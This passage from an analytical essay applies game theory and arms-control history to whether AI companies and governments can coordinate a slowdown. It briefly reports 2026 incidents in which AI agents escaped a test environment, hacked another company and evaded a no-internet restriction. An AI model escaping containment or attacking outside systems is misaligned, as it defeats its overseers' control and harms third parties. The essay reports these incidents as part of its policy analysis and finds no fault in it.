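| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Two-way | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | One-way | 16% | 86% |
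| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | One-way | Not tested | 2% |

A company that intends to race would still like its competitors to hold back, so the relevant stag hunts are the ones with Aumann's feature. In those games, the success rate with messages ranged from about one in five to more than four in five. The payoffs don't explain the gap, because when Charness ran the Manchester game in Barcelona with one-way slips, 84% of pairs reached the better outcome. The cause is unknown. Two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, a handwritten slip may be more convincing than a message on a screen, or the students may have been different. Promises helped in every stag hunt tested, but Charness's control suggests that they achieve almost nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

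Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders commit to a move before they wrote their message. The success rate fell to 38%. Of six groups of players, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating, and two were still split after ten rounds. If this carries over to AI, a pledge made after a company has bought the chips for its next training run should persuade its rivals less than one made before it decided to buy them.

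### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a shared disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If everyone knows exactly how much restraint will prevent the disaster, each party can see that its own defection would trigger the disaster. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150, every member lost €15. Before buying, each member proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

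If nine members buy 15 chips each, the tenth can reach the threshold of 150 by spending €6. The tenth member gets back €0.75 and avoids losing €15, so buying is worthwhile. In another version, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. With the usual €0.05 added, a €1 chip returns €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group, so members again face a prisoner's dilemma.

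When the students knew the threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster, and in each of the other two a single member bought far fewer chips than pledged. Around half the students bought exactly 15 chips, the equal share and the obvious focal point. All ten groups succeeded when the threshold was certain but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups failed. They proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average, and then bought fewer than 80. While 98% of students bought at least what they had pledged when the threshold was known, more than three quarters bought less than their pledge when it was unknown.

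AI resembles the version in which the students failed, because nobody knows which capability is the dangerous one. It can be hard to tell whether a developer has crossed even a threshold it set itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Several outside experts thought the models might have reached the level that OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which it had pledged to pause development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. If governments and companies behave like the students, they will announce ambitious joint goals, pledge less than the goals require and then deliver less than they pledged.

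In a later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation survives a little uncertainty about the threshold and fails only when the range of possible thresholds is wide. Research that narrows down where the danger lies could therefore help long before it finds the exact point. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. However, the encouraging result about uncertain losses applies only where everyone accepts that the loss would be serious. The students always stood to lose at least €10, whereas some influential people in AI doubt that there is any disaster to avoid.

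Governments and companies could also draw a line of their own, such as a particular test result, well short of where they think the danger might begin. Everyone would then know where the line was, but crossing it would not in itself cause a disaster, so the threat of disaster would no longer enforce the agreement. The line would hold only if the others all recognised a crossing, treated it as the end of the deal and started racing. A blurred or arbitrary line would fail for the same reason that "some gas" fails.

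### The employee statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but its signatories did not promise to slow down. One early version had 1,171 names, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

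John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, went further and wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies see that the others all think "we need to slow this down" (comment saved that day by akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*).

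The signatures support Schulman's claim much better than Klingner's, because the signatories hold different views about pacing AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was not sure that automated AI research was the right thing to pace. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. A rival reading the list learns that all these people want there to be a way to slow down, but not when any of them would use it.

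The wording made this breadth possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures while signatories meant something far worse. thezvi, who quoted this criticism at length, agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was worth accepting to get so many important names. A vaguer text attracts more signatures but creates less common knowledge. The signatories were a small minority of the staff, about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google by one rough count, though both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

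Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because any company that slows down alone risks defeat. But the same is true in the stag hunt, where a party that holds back alone gets 0. The two games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that all the others were holding back, and the signatories did not address that.

On 12 September Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down jointly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported the reply of David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, that they were the frontier themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. On the coordination view this is a fair challenge, because if the companies all prefer joint restraint and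 have said so in public, they should have little reason to wait. One possible reason is competition law, which Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, listed among the obstacles when she signed in July. Amodei said that restraint also required negotiations with China. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". For a government that sees the payoffs this way, racing is the better move even if China restrains. If restraint benefits each party only when everyone restrains, one party that is certain to race makes racing the best response for all the others.

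## The signalling view: costly restraint shows what a rival intends

In the stag hunt, a party should hold back only if it is fairly sure that its rival will too. The rival's promise is poor evidence, because a rival that means to race would make the same promise. A gesture can be better evidence if an insincere party would lose more by making it than it could gain. The economist Michael Spence set out this reasoning in 1973, using job applicants as his example. He argued that even a degree that taught nothing useful could show employers which applicants were able, if less able people found it too much trouble to get one. Such a signal *separates* the two types, because only one of them finds it worth sending.

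### The price of being trusted

Call a rival with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs a *racer* and one with the stag hunt payoffs a *willing partner*. Suppose the other side will restrain itself if it trusts the rival and race if it doesn't. A racer gets 1 if it isn't trusted and 5 if it is, because it can then race against a restrained opponent. A willing partner gets 2 if it isn't trusted and 4 from mutual restraint if it is. Being trusted therefore raises a racer's payoff by 4 and a willing partner's by only 2, so a gesture distinguishes them only if making it lowers a racer's payoff by more than 4 and a willing partner's by less than 2.

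A gesture can't show the observer which party is honest if both would lose the same amount by making it. If each would lose 1, both will make it. If each would lose 3, only the racer will, which is the opposite of what the observer needs. The racer wants the observer's trust more than the honest party does because it plans to exploit that trust.

A useful gesture gives up something that matters more to a racer than to a willing partner. An army that scraps its bridging equipment loses much of its ability to attack across a river but little of its ability to defend itself. The gesture doesn't have to deter every racer. Suppose the observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be a willing partner or a racer, and that every willing partner but only half of racers would make the gesture. Out of 100 possible rivals, 50 willing partners and 25 racers then make it, so a rival that makes it is a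 willing partner with probability 50/75, or 2/3, which is the confidence that restraint requires in the stag hunt table.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), a paper about threats, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government that wants to show it would fight for an ally can *sink costs*, for example by mobilising troops, which takes money it can't recover whether or not it fights. It can also *tie its hands* with a public pledge, which hurts it only if it backs down and has to face its voters.

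The same distinction applies to promises of restraint. Suppose A makes a promise with a penalty of 3 for breaking it, as in the earlier example of a commitment device. A willing partner loses nothing by making this promise, and even a racer that is trusted does better to keep it. B still can't tell which kind of rival A is, but it no longer needs to know. If the penalty is only 1, a racer gets 4 by breaking the promise, so the promise again gives B no assurance.

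In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because nobody would believe a signal that a bluffer would be willing to send. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war because it makes backing down hard. Fearon accepted that real governments sometimes bluff and that his models don't explain why.

### Building trust in two steps

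Andrew Kydd applied costly signals to reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, two sides that are unsure of each other interact twice, so what each does first affects whether the other trusts it later. With the payoffs used here, if A and B each think there is an even chance that the other is a racer, even two willing partners would race in a single round. Splitting the deal into two steps, each carrying part of the payoffs, can help. If both sides restrain in the first step, each trusts the other in the second, and otherwise both race.

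Restraint in the first step lowers a racer's payoff by 2 if the other side restrains and by 1 if it races, an average loss of 1.5. A willing partner that restrains gains 1 if the other side also restrains and loses 2 if it races, an average loss of 0.5. The table scales these losses to the size of the first step and compares them with what each type can expect to gain in the second.

| | First step carries 10% | First step carries 60% |
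|---|---|---|
| Racer's cost of restraining first | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Racer's later gain from being trusted | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Willing partner's cost of restraining first | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Willing partner's later gain from being trusted | 0.9 | 0.4 |

When the first step is large, a racer would lose more from restraint than it would gain, so it races and reveals its intentions. A willing partner still gains from restraint. When the first step is small, a racer gives up only 0.15 to gain 1.8, so it imitates a willing partner and restraint no longer reveals what either side intends. If the first step is the right size, willing partners can identify each other as long as each believes there is at least a 3/7 chance that the other is willing, well below the 2/3 required in a single round.

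Kydd likewise concluded that a reassuring gesture has to be large enough to deter an untrustworthy side from making it, but not so risky that a trustworthy side won't make it either. He applied this to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return. He also promised to pull assault-crossing units out of Eastern Europe, which a government planning to invade the West would have wanted to keep there.

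Even so, the signal didn't persuade everyone at once. The new American national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and many doubters changed their minds only after Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall later that year. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders judging an adversary's intentions often relied on personal impressions and existing beliefs, and ignored some of the costly actions that theorists expect them to notice. A signal can therefore meet the model's conditions and still fail because of how the receiving leaders judge it.

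### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest experiment with unilateral restraint between rivals began on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, along with those it held at home. These were roughly 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads for battlefield use. The United States would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and naval air bases, destroying some and storing the rest. Bush took strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert and cancelled plans for mobile long-range missiles. He asked the Soviet Union to do likewise but didn't make his own steps depend on it.

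Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to remove tactical weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines. The Soviet Union would move warheads for air-defence missiles into central storage and destroy some of them. He took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert, halted nuclear tests for a year and said the country would cut its strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that START allowed.

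The Soviet Union dissolved in December. On 28 January 1992 Bush announced further cuts to strategic programmes, including an end to B-2 bomber production after 20 aircraft. The next day the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed Gorbachev's promises and added to them. Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical warheads, half of its air-defence warheads and half of its air-launched tactical weapons. It would also stop making warheads for artillery, mines and land-based tactical missiles.

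Much of this happened quickly, whereas START took nine years to negotiate. By May 1992 Russia had brought back the tactical warheads stationed in the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush reported that the American withdrawals were complete. But the United States didn't finish dismantling its nuclear artillery shells until 2003. According to a widely cited estimate, the two sides took about 17,000 weapons out of service.

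The promises didn't provide for inspections or data exchange. Outsiders could see that units had left and that storage sites had closed, but they couldn't count the warheads that Russia dismantled. They also didn't know how many it had started with, and estimates for 1991 ranged from about 15,000 to almost 22,000. In 2000 Russia reported that it had nearly finished the work. In October 2004 the American official Stephen Rademaker expressed concern that Russia had not kept all its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry objected that the measures were acts of goodwill, not obligations.

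The dispute has since grown. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 accused Russia of violating the initiatives. In 2023 Russia said it was moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, which it had already supplied with missiles able to carry them. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, which would reverse part of what Bush did.

The initiatives show that rivals can disarm on a large scale without a treaty, but are weaker evidence that costly restraint reveals intentions. Bush gave up little. With Germany reunited and the Warsaw Pact gone, American artillery shells in Germany could reach almost nothing but friendly territory, and much of the navy regarded its tactical weapons as a nuisance. A hostile American government might well have given up these weapons too. Washington kept its nuclear bombs in Europe, which it valued more, and didn't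 take up Gorbachev's offer to put air-launched weapons into storage on both sides. Both governments also wanted Soviet warheads under firm control before the country broke apart. The two sides already trusted each other far more than they had in 1988, so the initiatives may have resulted from that trust as much as they created it.

### Amodei's first essay and the challenge to go first

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI systems were starting to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that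 companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then negotiate with China. The most ambitious version was a full pause, and a less ambitious one was a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, which he compared to Cold War caps on missiles.

Anthropic's only unconditional commitment was to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to them, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this let others watch the company but didn't slow it down, and that any real slowdown always depended on somebody else. David Sacks made the same complaint and proposed a test of sincerity. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without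 waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks's test is too strict. A willing partner may also refuse to go first, because it would lose by restraining alone, so a refusal doesn't show that a company is a racer. Amodei gave roughly this reason when he wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. But this also means a company can give up part of its lead without falling behind, so it is reasonable to ask how much Anthropic and OpenAI have given up.

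### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused once. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covered.

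The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and disclosed the incident five days later. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the company said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers carried on as usual, and that the company said it would not restart the training run in which the incident happened.

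OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So for three weeks, a rival relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused.

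Abandoning a training run wastes what was spent on it, but a company that wanted only to win the AI race would probably have paused too. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and reached government websites, and lawmakers were calling for a crackdown. Even such a company would need to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI will interrupt training after an accident, but we can infer little from them about what it would do if its systems were working well and a competitor was catching up.

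### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic also stopped some training for several weeks after its own models misbehaved in tests, and disclosed the pause around the start of September. It had earlier abandoned a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

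Anthropic then made a more deliberate gesture by delaying the start of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the start would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment would be exempt.

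Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the delay sets the finished model back by six weeks and nobody else slows down, it uses up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Delays could also reduce revenue, since models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors that training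 pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has made such sacrifices before, giving up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". In October he wrote that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees, saying that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by circumstances (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In October he read the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety and as ruling out any pacing on its own beyond the evaluators (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

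*Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, is the most detailed attack on the delay. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Large projects often run late, so a company could present an ordinary slip as restraint. Anthropic also kept shipping products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November, shortly before the listing. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, as a risk to investors. The post concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. That risk ties the company's hands in one respect, by penalising lies about the delay, but it wouldn't stop the company from ending the delay early.

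The objection about products is weaker than the one about dates. Models on sale in the autumn had finished pretraining earlier, so a delay to the next one would affect sales only later. But this does mean that most of the cost to Anthropic is still to come. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. If investors had been rewarding the delay itself, a company that intended to keep racing would have been glad to announce one too. But the rise is hard to interpret because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day.

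Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, the six-week delay doesn't clearly show whether the company is a racer or a willing partner. Both would lose about the same sales in six weeks, and both would want to protect a valuable model from theft, which was the reason given in the prospectus. A racer loses more if it cares more about being ahead than a willing partner does, but it could accept a modest loss in exchange for rivals slowing down or a law that held them back.

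The 14-day wait is better designed as a signal. A company trying to outrun everyone would most want to use each new model to build the next, so it gives up more by waiting than a company content with a slower pace. Two weeks is not trivial either, since Anthropic's September and November releases were only 48 days apart. But its researchers can keep using the previous model, and the company decides which work counts as safety research. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a record of them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* made a related point about his first essay, that from outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes. A company that is racing could therefore announce the same wait, ignore it, and lose almost nothing unless somebody inside talked.

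## The cost-of-defection view: what a broken promise costs when no court will punish it

A promise that reveals nothing about a party's intentions can still change how that party behaves if breaking it would bring a large enough loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, when B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining as well, so A gains 2 by cheating. If breaking the promise would also lose A more than 2, A does better by keeping it.

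It matters when A has to pay. The commitment device described earlier penalised all racing, which made restraint the better move whatever B did. But voters, allies and customers seldom blame a party for racing once its rival has broken the deal. If A pays 2.5 for racing while B keeps its word, and nothing for racing against a racer, and the same goes for B, the payoffs become:

| Prisoner's dilemma with a breach cost of 2.5 | B restrains | B races |
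|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, because restraint is now the best reply to restraint, while racing is still the best reply to racing. If the cost of breach is *c* and the probability that B restrains is *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth (5 − *c*)*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should restrain once *p* exceeds 1/(*c* − 1). This threshold is 2/3 for a cost of 2.5, 1/2 for a cost of 3 and 1/4 for a cost of 5, so A still has to trust B to some extent.

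Without a court, the cost of defection has to come from other sources. Rivals can retaliate, audiences at home can punish a leader, people may dislike breaking their word, and companies may break laws written for other purposes. These costs only need to reach 2 in total.

### Retaliation and reputation

The earlier calculation showed that if A and B meet repeatedly and B answers any breach by racing for good, A has no reason to cheat once *d* reaches 1/2. That threshold comes from three of the payoffs:

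*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating, and the bottom is the drop from the cheat's payoff to the payoff from mutual racing. A bigger temptation therefore raises the required *d*. The discount factor *d* also reflects the chance that there will be no next round. Two perfectly patient parties that see a 60% chance of the race ending before the next round have a *d* of only 0.4, so the threat of retaliation won't deter either of them from cheating.

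Even when *d* is high enough, racing in every round remains an equilibrium, because neither side gains by showing restraint alone. Retaliation also has to last more than one round. If B forgives A after a single round of mutual racing, A loses only 2*d*, which for any *d* below 1 is less than the 2 it gained by defecting. Two rounds are enough if *d* is at least about 0.62. But B gets 1 instead of 3 in each round it retaliates, so A may reasonably expect B to accept an early apology.

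Rivals could do all this without signing anything, but an agreement can give both sides a shared definition of a breach. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that institutions help governments cooperate without a central enforcer by giving them information and common standards for judging each other's conduct.

Suppose the terms in the model are so vague that in each round there is a 10% chance that B mistakes honest conduct for a breach and starts racing for good. The agreement would then last ten rounds on average even if nobody cheated. A would also have less reason to protect an agreement it expects to lose, so the required *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.56. With a 30% chance of a mistake it rises to 0.71, and with a 50% chance no *d* below 1 is high enough.

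The White House accord is clear on some points and vague on others. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", empower an internal team to run them, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Anyone with access can check whether a company has an auditor and a committee. But two rivals could disagree in good faith about whether the controls are "robust", and a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises the question of which agency or document would decide.

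Parties sometimes prefer a weak form of agreement. Charles Lipson, another political scientist, argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments like informal agreements partly because they are quicker to make, easier to change and less conspicuous than treaties. A government that expects to want a way out therefore has reason to choose an informal text, and its partners should take that into account.

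A breach can also harm A's dealings with parties other than B. The law professor Andrew Guzman made this kind of reputation central to *How International Law Works* (2008), alongside reciprocity and retaliation. With a *d* of 0.4, A loses only 1.33 from B's retaliation, which is too little to deter cheating. If other partners also trust A less, and A loses another 1.2 in every later round as a result, its total loss rises to 2.13 and it does better to keep its word.

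How far a bad reputation spreads is uncertain. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, so a breach in one field may do little damage in others. Trading partners might still trust a government that had broken a promise about AI. They would also learn less about a government's reliability from a breach under extraordinary temptation, since even a fairly reliable government might have given in.

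### Audiences at home

Fearon introduced audience costs in a 1994 article about threats, as a penalty leaders face for backing down, on top of losing whatever was in dispute. He argued that this makes threats from democratic leaders more believable, because voters can remove those leaders. A public promise of restraint could work the same way, with leaders penalised for racing instead of for backing down.

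Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, tested whether voters react this way in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In his experiments, run within surveys of more than a thousand American adults, respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the president threatens to stop the invasion by force and then does nothing, and in another the president stays out from the start. The victim fares the same in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. A similar experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in 2012 found a difference of about 22 points.

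Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, objected that the two versions differ in more than whether the president was consistent. When the president backs down, a hawk may disapprove because the invasion went ahead, and a dove because the president made a threat at all, even if neither cares about broken promises. Chaudoin therefore ran a survey in May and June 2012 about a politician deciding whether to put up trade barriers. Everyone read arguments for and against the barriers, and Chaudoin randomly assigned whether the argument against was that they broke international agreements.

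Across the sample, approval of the decision fell significantly when people learned of the breach. Almost all of the drop came from people who had no opinion about trade. Supporters and opponents of free trade reacted much less, because they already knew which policy they wanted. In a follow-up survey, the risk of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law both moved opinion more than inconsistency did. So part of the approval a leader loses at home reflects voters' concern about retaliation, and adding that loss to the harm from retaliation itself would count some of it twice.

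Surveys also can't show whether leaders feel this pressure in office. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for evidence of it in international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats they couldn't get out of. They left the time, place and trigger vague, and if they backed down they could say the threat had never covered the case. Voters cared more about the policy than about whether it matched what the leader had said before, and they worried about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened didn't understand the mechanism in the way the theory assumes. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

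If AI agreements are similar, voters who want AI to slow down will object to racing whether or not the government promised restraint, and voters who want to beat China will forgive the breach. The broken promise itself would lose the government support only among people who haven't made up their minds. Many people may be undecided at first, since few have firm views on limits to training runs, but rival politicians would try to win them over as soon as the limit became controversial.

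Companies have audiences too, mainly staff, customers and investors. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It later took on a contract with Israel, dismissed employees who protested against it, and in 2025 withdrew the promise, citing competition and geopolitics. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford recounts this in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* and concludes that a company can abandon such a promise with few immediate consequences unless governments and the public hold it to account. The employees whose protests led to Google's promise couldn't make the company keep it.

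### The reluctance to break a promise

When a reporter asked President Trump whether the White House accord was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A moral commitment may still affect behaviour, since many people keep promises to strangers even when they would gain by cheating and nobody could punish them.

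In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight students share a resource that, like a fishery, returned less to everyone if overused. In the version with the strongest temptation to overuse it, groups that couldn't communicate earned 21% of the greatest possible net return. Groups that could talk once earned 55%, and groups that could talk repeatedly earned 73%, although nothing bound them to what they had agreed. Groups that talked and then chose to let members fine each other did best, earning about 90% after paying for the fines. Groups that could fine each other but not talk earned 37% before the cost of the fines and 9% after it, partly because members used fines to take revenge.

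Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) pooled 45 comparisons and also found that communication raised cooperation, by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect for social psychology. Talking face to face worked more than twice as well as exchanging written messages.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied promises using a game in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). The first player could take $5 and leave $5 for a partner, or trust the partner instead. A trusted partner could keep $14 and leave the first player nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. A first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had rolled. Without messages, 44% of partners chose to roll. When partners could first write a message in their own words, 67% did. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the increase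 to guilt, since people don't like to disappoint expectations they have raised.

Yet in the prisoner's dilemma that Charness had run in Barcelona, senders kept only 7 of their 71 promises. The wording may explain much of the difference. Those senders filled in a standard slip, whereas senders in the later experiment wrote their own messages. When Charness and Dufwenberg repeated the later experiment in 2010 with a ready-made promise that partners could send, it worked much less well than the free-form messages had. Official declarations, which committees draft and leaders sign, are more like the standard slip. Governments and companies also act through many people, most of whom never promised anything themselves.

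Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a game modelled on the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets and others review their progress. The participants were 195 students in groups of five. Each had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the risk of this loss by two percentage points. Above 50 chips, contributing a €1 chip therefore returned €0.45 on average to the person who gave it and €2.25 to the group as a whole, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

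Each group first set a joint target, and then each member pledged an amount, but neither was binding. In three of the four versions, members also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either before contributing, halfway through or at the end. Since all the groups made pledges, the experiment measured the effect of adding public review but couldn't measure the effect of pledging itself.

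With review, targets rose significantly when the grading came before the contributions or after them, and pledges rose somewhat in all three versions with review. Contributions rose much less. In the most successful version, with grading at the end, they were 19% higher than without review, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.112). The average risk of disaster fell from 84% to 62%. In all four versions, groups pledged less than their target and contributed less than they pledged.

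The students did notice broken promises. When grading came at the end, a member who had pledged more got a worse grade for the same contribution. But a bad grade cost nothing, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that a single member who held back early often led the others to hold back too. Ostrom's groups did better when they could add a fine to the same kind of disapproval. Members also graded themselves more kindly than their peers did, with an average final grade of 2.4 from themselves and 3.6 from their peers (lower is better). Parties to an AI agreement may likewise each believe that they have kept their word and that the others have not, which is another reason to define a breach precisely.

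### Ordinary law and company promises

Even if nobody can sue a company just for breaking a safety pledge, the breach may help to prove that the company misled customers, acted carelessly or deceived investors. Governments that sign pledges don't face these risks.

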